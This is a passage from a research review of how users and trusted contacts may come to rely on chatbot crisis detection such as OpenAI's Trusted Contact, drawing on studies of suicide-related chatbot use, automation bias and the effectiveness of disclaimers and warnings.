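Varadarajan and colleagues computed a score that is positive when someone prefers crisis resources or a human handoff to further conversation. It averaged +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with some, and +0.07 among those with two or more markers of risk. The researchers conclude that the people who may most need escalation want it least. The trend is fairly clear, but a score near zero means that the highest-risk group was indifferent on average, not opposed. The score also combines helpline numbers with human handoffs,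 so it can't show which of them appealed less to people at higher risk. None of the six replies involved messaging a relative or friend, as Trusted Contact does.

There is some evidence on the other side. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) cites a survey of US adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside resources, and worried less about potential harms. But a referral lets the user decide whether to act on it, so someone could want referrals and still not want the chatbot to alert anybody.

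### Whether they also told a person

In mid-2025, Ajmani and colleagues recruited 53 US adults through the charity Mental Health America and collected their written accounts of turning to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. After using the chatbot, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. Another 22% used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, and 16% went to sleep. No one reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot kept recommending one.

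Fewer than half of participants reported turning to another person after using the chatbot. Nobody knows how many would have done so without it, and some had no one available at that hour. The sample probably overrepresents people who like chatbots, since 79% were satisfied with the conversation. Only four participants described active suicidal thoughts as the trigger for the conversation. The researchers asked about motives, alternatives and what happened next, but apparently not whether participants had expected the chatbot to recognize danger.

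A chatbot's advice may affect whether people keep a backup, meaning a way to stay safe without the system. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people whose chatbot had suggested contacting a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable association with contacting a professional. Respondents were recalling events over a year, and people with supportive friends may be more likely both to get the suggestion and to act on it. Still, the standard referral to professional or crisis support, which operators have made nearly universal, may be less useful for maintaining a backup than suggesting a particular person to contact.

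### Who they think is watching

Privacy research comes closest to showing what users believe happens to their messages after they send them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how the companies stored or used what they typed, and thirteen never read privacy policies. Seven believed that US health privacy law protected their conversations, which is generally untrue. One of them had signed confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen and assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained something similar.

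Users who believe that therapists' rules apply to a chatbot could expect it either to keep a crisis secret or to alert someone. This woman seems to have expected secrecy. But therapists can break confidentiality when a patient's life is at risk, and a user who knows that might expect a chatbot to warn somebody too. Kwesi and colleagues were studying privacy and do not report which their participants expected.

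Nine of the 21 did want chatbots to detect conversations about mental health automatically, so that the chatbots could offer privacy warnings or disappearing conversations. An operator would be badly mistaken to treat this as support for alerting relatives.

The most direct remark comes from a Reddit post that Varadarajan and colleagues paraphrase in the first part of their study. The writer wondered whether triggering all of the system's safety protocols, even by saying something very direct, would bring any human intervention. This person had evidently thought about detection but didn't know what it led to. One post isn't enough to tell how common that is. The Reddit material ends in January 2026 and the interviews by Kwesi and colleagues date from 2024, so both precede Trusted Contact, and beliefs may have changed since its launch.

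### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, told Hepburn the story in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter's ChatGPT Log*. About six months after the death, Rottenberg's best friend thought of checking her ChatGPT history. It showed that Rottenberg had told a therapist persona called Harry that she was going to kill herself. She had not been confiding in her human therapist.

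The case shows why it matters to distinguish between recognizing distress, advising someone to get help and telling another person. Reiley recalls ChatGPT responding to her daughter's distress with sympathy and calling her brave for speaking up. She does not say in either interview whether any separate monitoring software flagged the conversation.

Scripps News reported that Rottenberg had told ChatGPT in a prompt not to refer her to professionals or outside resources, and to keep everything private. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, Harry still suggested a safety plan, which is usually a written list of coping steps and people to contact.

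But ChatGPT did not alert anyone else, and Reiley points out that it had no means of doing so. OpenAI launched Trusted Contact fifteen months after her daughter's death, and the feature would have worked only if Rottenberg had chosen to name someone.

In December 2024 she phoned her parents and told them she had considered taking her own life, then persuaded them that the moment had passed. Scripps News's report that nobody knew she was considering suicide is therefore too simple. Her parents had reason to worry, but they didn't know what she had told ChatGPT about her intentions.

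The privacy instruction may not mean that Reiley's daughter feared an alert. Reiley says her daughter got the persona from Reddit, so the wording may not have been her own, and someone can want privacy without having thought about alerts. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she counted on ChatGPT to summon help, either. Reiley believes her daughter used it as "a release valve" so that she could keep her secret. Reiley also told Scripps News that the family cannot know whether, without ChatGPT, her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person.

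### People who don't want anyone to know

Reiley wants chatbots to switch to a different mode, perhaps one that brings in outside help, when a user states a clear suicidal plan. But she suspects that many people use chatbots because a chatbot "does not have the power to rat them out". If she is right, the feature she wants would drive away some of the people it is meant to help.

There is a fair amount of evidence that people use chatbots to avoid telling others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 62% said they turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry another person. Only 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to, so many had someone they trusted but didn't tell them. About a fifth were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant said that being hospitalized would leave nobody to look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

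Younger users give similar reasons. A 22-year-old woman in *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* said she vents to ChatGPT when she feels suicidal and can't talk to anyone in her life without worrying them. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, one adolescent found a chatbot almost easier to open up to because "you know it's not human".

These people may never have considered whether the operator could alert someone. But if it alerted their family, it would cause the worry they were trying to prevent. The alert might still save a life, but they would probably stop talking honestly with that chatbot, and perhaps with other sources of help. This is an inference, since none of these studies followed people after a chatbot had alerted someone about them.

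Research on human services makes the inference more plausible. The young adults in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* feared that professionals would report them to the authorities or have them hospitalized against their will, so some hid suicidal thoughts from those professionals. One student didn't know the state's reporting laws and so held back from a university counsellor. Saltz and Leibowicz note that some people avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold.

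Not knowing the rules deterred the student as much as the rules themselves did. Users of Trusted Contact have a similar doubt because they can't know what the reviewers will decide, but it is smaller because they choose the contact and get a warning first.

Detection can also become less effective when users know about the alerts. In the earlier example, the system detects 90% of the crises users mention but only 45% of all crises, because half of the people in danger say nothing. If one in five of those who would have spoken stay silent because they know about the alerts, the 45% falls to 36% (again, an illustrative figure), while the operator's own tests would still show 90%.

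Someone who wants help but can't face asking a friend for it might instead speak more plainly on learning that the words would reach a person. The Reddit writer who wondered about human intervention also asked whether there was a way to connect by phone without reaching such an extreme point. It is unknown which group is larger, and the answer could differ between adults who choose their own contact and teenagers whose contact is a parent.

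### Whether anyone drops a backup

Reliance on detection can do harm only if a person expects the system to notice a crisis and therefore does less for their own safety. Existing studies measure related things. The "reliance" scale from Varadarajan and colleagues covers whether people need AI to cope, struggle to use it less, or keep using it when it disrupts their lives, so someone could get the top score without ever expecting an alert.

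In the same survey, 16.3% of participants, about 33 people, said that AI was the only support they used for their mental health. Of these, 70% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, compared with 51.5% of the whole sample. Most participants in care, and most of those not in care, also said that AI replaced some support they would otherwise have sought. The researchers say they can't tell whether AI displaced other support or filled its absence. Even if AI clearly displaced other support, that would not show that people expected it to detect a crisis, because they might find a chatbot cheaper, kinder or easier to reach at night.

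In *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts*, Heo, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked 58 people with significant depression or anxiety how likely they would be to seek help for suicidal thoughts from various sources. On average, participants were less inclined to use a chatbot than to turn to people they knew or to professionals. After adjusting for a general tendency to seek help, the researchers found that people more inclined to use a chatbot were less inclined to tell friends but more inclined to tell a partner. With so few participants and several sources to compare, either result could be due to chance. Heo and colleagues call their findings preliminary and leave open whether chatbots replace other help.

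No published study appears to have tested whether people drop a backup because they expect detection. Laboratory research on automation gives some reason to think they might, but it mostly concerns people doing a task rather than people in despair. A direct test would ask users, before any crisis, whom they would tell and whether they expect the chatbot to notice or alert anyone. The operator would then offer a feature such as Trusted Contact to a random half of them, and researchers would repeat the questions some months later. If those offered the feature came to expect more from the chatbot and named fewer people they would tell, that would be good evidence that they had dropped a backup.

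The researchers would also have to question the contacts, since they are the ones who hear nothing for months. It would help just to know whether they check in with the person more often, less often or about as often as they did before agreeing to the role.

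## How do people come to trust an alarm that usually works?

People come to trust an alarm mainly by seeing it work over time. They then tend to check less for themselves. In experiments, they missed problems that an automated aid had failed to flag, even though the researchers had told them the aid was imperfect. A warning also has less effect on people who have already taken a risk many times without harm. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students and pilots in flight simulations, doctors diagnosing invented patients, and volunteers playing for small sums. None of these experiments involved crisis detection, and their findings apply much better to some of the people who might depend on it than to others.

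### Trust that matches performance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on machines too much or too little. It defines trust as an attitude: someone expects a person or machine to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is the behavior that follows. Trust guides reliance particularly when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully. Crisis detection is surely such a system, since users can't inspect the classifier and a trusted contact can't even see the conversation.

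Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and people who trust it too little leave a capable system unused. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) applies the same idea to automated driving, where too much trust is dangerous and too little wastes the technology. With Trusted Contact, a brother trusts the system too little if he dismisses a real alert about his sister as a glitch, and too much if he stops phoning her because no alert has come.

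Trust can be right on average but wrong in the case that matters, so Lee and See also consider its resolution, meaning how closely trust follows differences in what the system can do. A user whose trust had high resolution would expect the detector to catch a plain statement more reliably than a veiled hint. Lee and See consider specificity too, meaning how far trust attaches to a particular component or moment. ChatGPT's replies and the monitoring behind its alerts are separate, so someone impressed by the replies may trust the monitoring even though they have learned almost nothing about it.

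### What misses and false alarms do to trust

The distinction between compliance with alerts and reliance on silence goes back to Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, which uses the example of a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor. On Meyer's analysis, a rational person would decide the two separately, acting on alerts more readily the more often alerts are right, and relaxing more during silence the more often silence is right.

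When danger is rare, a detector's silence is nearly always right, even if the detector is poor. In the earlier example of a sister with a 2% risk, silence was right 98.8% of the time with the detector that caught 40% of crises and 99.8% with the one that caught 90%, a difference too small for her brother to notice from experience.

People don't keep the two responses as separate as Meyer's analysis recommends. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no help, and the other three had a spoken alert. For one of these groups, the alert was perfect. For another, it gave 32 false alarms but no misses. For the last,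 it gave no false alarms but missed the problem in 32 of those 40 trials.

Students with the miss-prone alert stopped relying on its silence. They watched the gauge themselves, which made their tracking somewhat worse, and responded to 95% of the failures that the alert missed. They still complied when the alert sounded, responding in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds).

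False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. Students who had heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, presumably because they checked the gauge first. Their tracking was also poor while the alert was silent, which suggests they kept watching the gauge then too, even though this alert never missed a failure. They were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no aid (2.04 compared with 3.03 on a standard measure). Each group had about eight students, so the sizes of these effects are rough.

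Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust more than misses do, because people notice false alarms at once but may notice a miss late or never. If so, when OpenAI's human reviewers stop false alarms in Trusted Contact, they spare contacts needless fright but also remove the errors most likely to make a contact doubt the system. Contacts see only the messages they receive, not the misses that remain, so the better the reviewers do their job, the more reliable the whole system will look to contacts.

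### Checking less when the aid is steady

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied how attention changes over time. Forty people each spent four half-hour sessions in a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft for malfunctions. For some, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

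After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. For some of them the routine was constantly poor, so it seems that consistency, as well as high reliability, can dull attention. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other things to do, as parents and friends nearly always have.

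Skitka's NASA report *Automation* measured how much people miss because they have an aid. Eighty students flew eight short simulated flights containing 100 events that called for a response, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid might miss events or give wrong advice, but that the other instruments were always accurate.

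The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, while students without it missed only 0.18. Skitka calls these misses omission errors. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Following such a recommendation is a commission error. Almost a quarter of the students followed the bad advice all six times, and only one never did. Automation bias covers both kinds of error.

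The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still failed to check, which suggested that they trusted it too much in practice. Lowering people's opinion of a system may therefore not fix their reliance on it. A parent might tell a researcher that the alerts are probably unreliable and still stop checking on their child. Skitka had no group that believed the aid was perfect, so the experiment can't show whether the caution reduced errors, only that many errors happened despite it.

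Students with the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They missed a little over two more of the unannounced events but responded correctly to many more of the announced ones. Crisis detection might similarly help more people than it harms while increasing the danger for those it misses.

Some obvious remedies worked poorly. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that crews of two were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors, possibly because an alert reminds people to check it and silence doesn't. A family might likewise learn to question alerts but not silence, and a second parent may not add much protection if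 both are waiting for the same notification.

Holding people accountable for their performance has had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only after the experiment, and it may be that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Still, OpenAI tells trusted contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, which could weaken the sense of accountability that was associated with more checking among the pilots.

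### Doctors with a chatbot

Automation bias also affects people who use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual resources. Half of the doctors received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

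Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors did no harm in the three cases with sound advice, the loss in the flawed cases was about twice as large. The doctors' preferred diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so their trust was mostly voluntary.

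No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether access to it helped or harmed the doctors overall. It also tested wrong advice rather than silence, so the closest parallel in a crisis would be a chatbot reply that plays down the danger and is accepted by a worried relative. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but judging by the flight simulations, doctors may check less carefully for those that remain. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), which describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students, notes that research on automation bias at that stage of training is still limited.

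### Being told and finding out

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a warning that gives the odds, or from experience, by taking the risk and seeing what happens. *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) cites earlier experiments in which people gave rare events too much weight after reading a description and too little after learning from outcomes. One likely reason is that a short run of outcomes often contains no rare event.

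Users of crisis detection may have both a disclaimer's description of the system and their own experience of its correct responses, so the question is how people combine the two. Barron and colleagues had volunteers choose between two buttons 100 times. One always paid 10 cents. The other paid 13 cents but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15 on each press. Half of the volunteers got a warning with the exact odds before they started. The other half got it after 50 choices, along with a statement that the risk had been there from the beginning.

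The timing of the warning made a clear difference. In the second half of one experiment, where everyone could see what both buttons paid each time, people warned at the start chose the risky button 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those warned late. In another, where any losses came only at the end, the figures were 46% and 71%. The first experiment in the series showed a smaller gap of 19 points, which could have been due to chance. Timing shouldn't matter to a perfectly rational person, because fifty presses of the risky button have about a 95% chance of causing no loss even when the warning is true, so a safe run of that length is hardly a reason to doubt it.

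Barron and colleagues found two causes of the difference. People gave more weight to a warning that came first, and they tended to repeat their earlier choices. The researchers attributed most of the difference to the first cause.

An early warning isn't always enough. In a fourth experiment, volunteers spent the first half watching what each button paid without choosing. The timing of the warning then made no significant difference, and even those warned at the start later chose the risky button 77% of the time. An early warning seems to work when people are making the decision it concerns. Someone who accepts a chatbot's terms at sign-up isn't deciding whom to call in a crisis, and may then have months of good experiences before that decision arises.

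The risky button also paid more on average, so choosing it wasn't necessarily a mistake. But when Barron and colleagues described both buttons in full to new volunteers, only 28% chose the risky one for all 100 plays. Seeing the small gains apparently made the gamble more attractive than reading about them did.

Similar patterns appear outside the laboratory. Barron and colleagues report that after the US drug regulator ordered its strongest warning for the stomach drug cisapride in 1995, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. This comparison is more confounded than the experiments, because repeat users may have needed the drug more, and having tolerated it was some evidence that it was safe for them. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a wider "familiarity effect": people who feel familiar with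 a product are less likely to notice, read, recall or follow its warnings. That feeling doesn't correlate strongly with how much they have used the product. Someone could therefore feel familiar with a crisis alert they have never seen, perhaps from the news or because they use the chatbot every day.

Barron and colleagues told their volunteers the exact odds, which is a stronger warning than any chatbot user gets. OpenAI's caution about Trusted Contact includes no miss rate, so a user has only a vague description to weigh against many vivid experiences.

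### Ten easy cases

Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 95% of easy cases, such as a plain statement of intent, and 40% of hard ones, such as hints spread over several evenings. The chance that it catches ten easy cases in a row is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Most people who met ten easy cases would therefore see no misses, and most of the rest would see only one.

A perfect run of easy cases contains no information about hard ones, but people might think it does if they assume all cases are alike. If that were true, ten successes in a row would be excellent evidence that the detector catches more than 40% of cases, because a detector with a 40% rate would produce such a run only about once in 10,000 attempts. But cases differ, and nothing on the screen marks them as easy or hard, so a person's trust may have low resolution. Someone who expects the detector to work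 at least 95% of the time may carry that expectation into a hard case, where the chance of an alert is 40%.

Ten successes in a row are weaker evidence than they seem, even about easy cases. A detector that caught only 75% of easy cases would still produce such a run about 6% of the time, assuming each case is independent of the others. The ChatGPT Health results suggest that they aren't independent, because the same wording tends to trigger the banner every time or never. If so, more than 60% of that detector's users would have a perfect run, because each person tends to repeat their own wording, and they would learn even less from it about how the detector handles other wordings.

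Few people will experience ten crises, so most will judge the system on other evidence. A worried parent might test it by typing some alarming sentences, but these would probably be blunt and therefore easy to detect. Other people will have seen screenshots of the helpline panel, or will go by how sensibly the chatbot talks about everything else.

### From the console to a crisis

In the study by Dixon and colleagues, the students' miss-prone alert caught only 8 of 40 failures, or 20%, close to the 18% of responses in which ChatGPT Health showed its crisis banner. The students coped well with it because they had three advantages that someone relying on a crisis banner lacks. The researchers had told them which kind of error to expect, failures occurred in half of the trials, and the screen flashed green or red after each trial to show whether they had been right.

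A person in crisis may meet the system only once, so they have no run of successes to make them complacent. They also aren't monitoring it as the students were. Any expectations they have must come from elsewhere, such as the operator's announcement, a friend's remark, or months of helpful conversation about other things. They might just as well expect nothing. They are the best placed of everyone involved to notice a miss, because they know how they feel and can see that no banner has appeared. But someone who expected a banner could take its absence to mean that their situation isn't serious, and be harmed by relying on the system in this way. No experiment described here tested whether people draw that conclusion.

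The laboratory findings fit parents and trusted contacts better, since these people have other things to do and experience a long, steady silence. The feedback they get is worse than none because it is nearly always reassuring. In the brother's case, there is a 2% chance each month that his sister is in serious danger. If the months are independent, the chance of a whole year without a crisis is about 78%. In such a year, he would be right every month to take silence as a sign that she was safe, even if OpenAI had switched the detector off. He may also mistake a miss for a success, because if his sister gets through a terrible night alone and never mentions it, he will count that month as another quiet one.

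There are also reasons to think relatives would do better than the students. A student lost very little by missing a gauge, but a brother who loves his sister has good reason to keep asking how she is. He may also find out when he phones her just for company. But she may tell him everything is fine when it isn't, so asking her is less reliable than reading the students' gauges, which were accurate and always available.

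Asking contacts afterwards whether they had relaxed would be unreliable. The pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues tended to "remember" seeing cues that they had expected but that were never there. A brother might sincerely but wrongly remember keeping a close eye on his sister. A record of how often he phoned her before and after he agreed to be her contact would be better evidence.

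## Do disclaimers change what people do?

Disclaimers sometimes change what people do, but the effect is usually small and often too weak to detect in experiments. Warnings on physical products make people behave somewhat more safely on average. The disclaimer on American dietary supplements, a closer parallel to an operator's disclaimer, barely changes what buyers believe. General warnings about AI errors have had mixed results. No published experiment appears to have tested a disclaimer of crisis detection, so any conclusion about its effect has to be drawn from research on other products and risks.

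### How a warning fails

The psychologist Michael Wogalter and his colleagues developed a widely used model of how warnings work. In this model, a person must notice the warning, look at it long enough to read it, understand it, believe it, feel motivated, and then act. A failure at any stage usually ends the process. Later stages can also affect earlier ones, since someone who already believes a product is safe may never look at its label.

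Even modest losses at each stage leave few people at the end. If 70% of people got past each of the five stages (an invented figure), only 17% would act on the warning. If the warning were printed so large that everyone noticed it, that would rise to 24%.

Suppose a man has agreed to be his sister's trusted contact. OpenAI advises against relying on the feature alone, but he has to open the help page to learn that. Even then, he may not realize that the advice applies to crises the software misses, because the reason OpenAI gives is that contacts aren't always available. If he does realize it, he may assume that OpenAI's lawyers wanted the disclaimer and that the system works well. If he takes the advice seriously, he has to keep phoning her on evenings when nothing seems wrong, for as long as he is her contact.

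### Terms that hardly anyone opens

Disclaimers in contracts mostly fail because few people read them. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, studied the browsing records of 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in a thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those left before they could have read more than a small part of it. If the same rate held for the million or so people who discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT each week, one or two thousand of them would have opened the terms, which contain nothing about crisis detection.

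Showing people the terms doesn't help much. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 US students to join a fictitious social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms of service that would take at least 15 minutes to read, and 98% missed clauses that included giving up a first-born child as payment. A missed alert would matter more to a parent than the social network did to the students, but a parent who links accounts when nothing seems wrong probably feels no more urgency than they did.

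A notice inside the product reaches more people, at least the first few times. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed in appearance held attention better. A chatbot's standing notice usually looks the same every day, so users may stop paying attention to it.

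People also have less reason to pay attention to disclaimers if their presence doesn't depend on how dangerous the situation is. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* reports that whether chatbots included disclaimers or refused to recommend remedies seemed to depend more on changes to the software than on the medical complaint. A user who sees a disclaimer on a question about a cold but none on a question about chest pain could reasonably conclude that disclaimers mean nothing.

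### The supplement label

Under a 1994 US law, companies can sell dietary supplements without showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the products work. Companies may not claim that a supplement treats a disease, but they may print vaguer phrases such as "supports heart health" on the label. The label must then state that the FDA has not evaluated the claim and that the product isn't intended to "diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any disease". The seller therefore implies a benefit and disclaims it on the same bottle, much as an operator launches a protective feature and advises people not to rely on it.

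The supplement disclaimer even has an advantage over OpenAI's, because sellers have to print it wherever they make the claim, as *Challenges for Personalized Nutrition in the Current United States Regulatory Framework* explains. A parent can read OpenAI's launch announcement without seeing the limits on its help page.

Kesselheim and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of the disclaimer on dietary supplements in the journal *Health Affairs* in 2015. According to the Tufts Health and Nutrition Letter's *Supplement Disclaimers Make Little Impact*, consumers either failed to notice the disclaimer or said it didn't change their view of the product. In randomized tests, people thought much the same of a product whether or not they saw the disclaimer. Many still believed that the FDA had evaluated the product after reading that it had not. In the largest survey, of 3,500 adults, 48.8% of supplement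 users and 45% of non-users wrongly thought that a government agency had to approve supplements as effective before sale.

Some consumers read and understood the disclaimer but thought it was there for the company's benefit. The trade magazine MM+M reported that many dismissed it as "a mandatory statement of liability protection". Their reaction makes some sense, because a disclaimer that every seller prints, on good and useless products alike, can't help a buyer tell them apart. Similarly, an operator could write "do not rely on this feature alone" about a detector that catches 90% of crises or one that catches 40%.

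The claim beside the disclaimer also works against it, and a few words of claim can have a large effect. In *Label Statements and Perceived Health Benefits of Dietary Supplements*, Assadourian, Peterson and Navar (2025) randomly assigned 4,403 US adults to see different labels. Some saw a fictional supplement called Viadin H. About 40% of those whose label mentioned the heart thought it would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack, roughly twice the share among those whose label mentioned the brain.

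The others saw labels for fish oil. When the label had no health claim, 53.9% thought the product would probably reduce the risk of a heart attack, compared with 62.5% when it had "supports heart health". A third label had the claim that the product "may reduce" the risk of heart disease, with small print on the back describing the research as "not conclusive". Of the people who saw it, 60.3% expected the benefit, nearly as many as with the vague claim. No label had the same claim without the small print, so the experiment can't show the effect of the small print. Among people who already took fish oil, the labels made no significant difference.

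The name of a safety feature may work like the words "heart health". Someone who learns that a friend has named them as a Trusted Contact could easily infer that OpenAI will contact them if the friend is in danger, and they may never see a page that corrects this. No one has tested whether people make this inference, though a study would be inexpensive.

Although not every disclaimer fails, *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed 18 experimental studies and found no evidence that mandatory disclaimers helped consumers. In the 15 studies that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions, the disclaimers were ineffective or harmful. In Green and Armstrong's own experiment, 317 people compared advertisements from two dentists who offered implants, only one of whom had credentials in implant dentistry. People who saw a government-mandated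 disclaimer recommended the dentist without credentials more often.

But the US Federal Trade Commission found that "strong" disclaimers could significantly change how much scientific support people thought a health claim had, according to The Tan Sheet's *Health Claims Conveying Limits To Scientific Support Evaluated In FTC Study*. Green and Armstrong's conclusion is therefore too sweeping, and wording probably matters a good deal. For crisis detection, OpenAI's statement that no system is perfect is a weak disclaimer compared with something like "this system misses many people who are in danger".

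The FDA may reduce how often the supplement disclaimer must appear on a label. In HealthDay's *FDA may reduce how often supplement warnings appear on labels*, a former head of the agency warned that companies could make the disclaimer less noticeable, while the health department said it would be no harder to find. If Kesselheim and colleagues are right, the change will make little difference to what buyers believe.

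### Warnings that do work

The supplement disclaimer is about who has checked the product, and it doesn't tell the buyer to do anything. Warnings that recommend a particular precaution have a better record. *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) pooled experiments that compared people who saw a product warning with people who didn't. On average, the warnings made people act more safely, though results varied a lot between experiments.

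Argo and Main (2004), in *Meta-Analyses of the Effectiveness of Warning Labels*, analysed attention, comprehension, recall, judgement and compliance separately. The distinction matters because success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. For example, a vivid label may attract attention without changing whether anyone complies. Compliance depended on how burdensome it was for the person. Purmehdi, Legoux and colleagues (2017), in *The Effectiveness of Warning Labels for Consumers*, also examined what a label's effect depends on.

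Even a little extra effort can make people less likely to follow a warning. In an experiment by Wogalter, Allison and McKenna (1989), people about to handle chemicals were more likely to follow a warning to wear a mask and gloves when the equipment was close at hand than when it was in another room. They faced the hazard right after reading the warning, whereas a trusted contact reads OpenAI's guidance months or years before any crisis, if at all.

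OpenAI advises people to call emergency services or a helpline if safety is in doubt. But someone who takes the absence of an alert as reassurance has no such doubt, so the advice never seems to apply. "Keep phoning her as often as you did before" would avoid this problem because a contact could follow it without first suspecting that anything was wrong. Calling takes little effort on any one evening, but the contact would have to keep it up through many uneventful months, and people tend to give more weight to experience than to a warning.

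### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people catch false information from AI while they are trying to get something done. It distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, because a person can doubt an answer and still use it. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures reviewed.

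This finding rests on few experiments. Only three of the 18 studies in the main table tested a general warning or disclaimer, and participants did quite different tasks in each.

#### Logic puzzles and jars of beans

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) is the most encouraging of the three. The researchers recruited 400 people in the US online. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The researchers deliberately included a lot of bad advice, and half the advice on the LSAT questions was wrong.

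One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words the model was least certain about, and for a fourth they removed the stated answer so that people had to work it out from the argument. The results below are for the LSAT questions and count only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

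| What people saw | Followed the advice when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Advice with the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed good and bad advice equally often. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly. It led people to follow bad advice less often without making them warier of good advice, while the other two changes seem to have made them warier of both. The disclaimer group was also the only one in which following bad advice raised confidence less than following good advice did.

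None of the changes significantly improved the ratio on the jar task. Even on the LSAT questions, the disclaimer group's final answers weren't detectably more accurate than those of people who saw the advice alone. Bo and colleagues tested three changes on two tasks with several measures, so one improvement that would arise by chance about 4% of the time is only moderate evidence.

Blanchard and colleagues nevertheless cite Bo and colleagues' experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That reading is harsh, because the experiment measured behaviour and the disclaimer changed it on the LSAT questions.

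However, the study's conditions favored the disclaimer. People saw it beside the advice just before deciding, they earned a bonus for being right, and the session took about ten minutes. Bo and colleagues warn that the effect may fade as people get used to the message, and suspect that disclaimers work best for new users and short interactions. The advice was also wrong so often that people soon benefited from being cautious, whereas when crises are rare, a contact who ignores the disclaimer will nearly always turn out to have been right.

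#### ChatGPT's own warning

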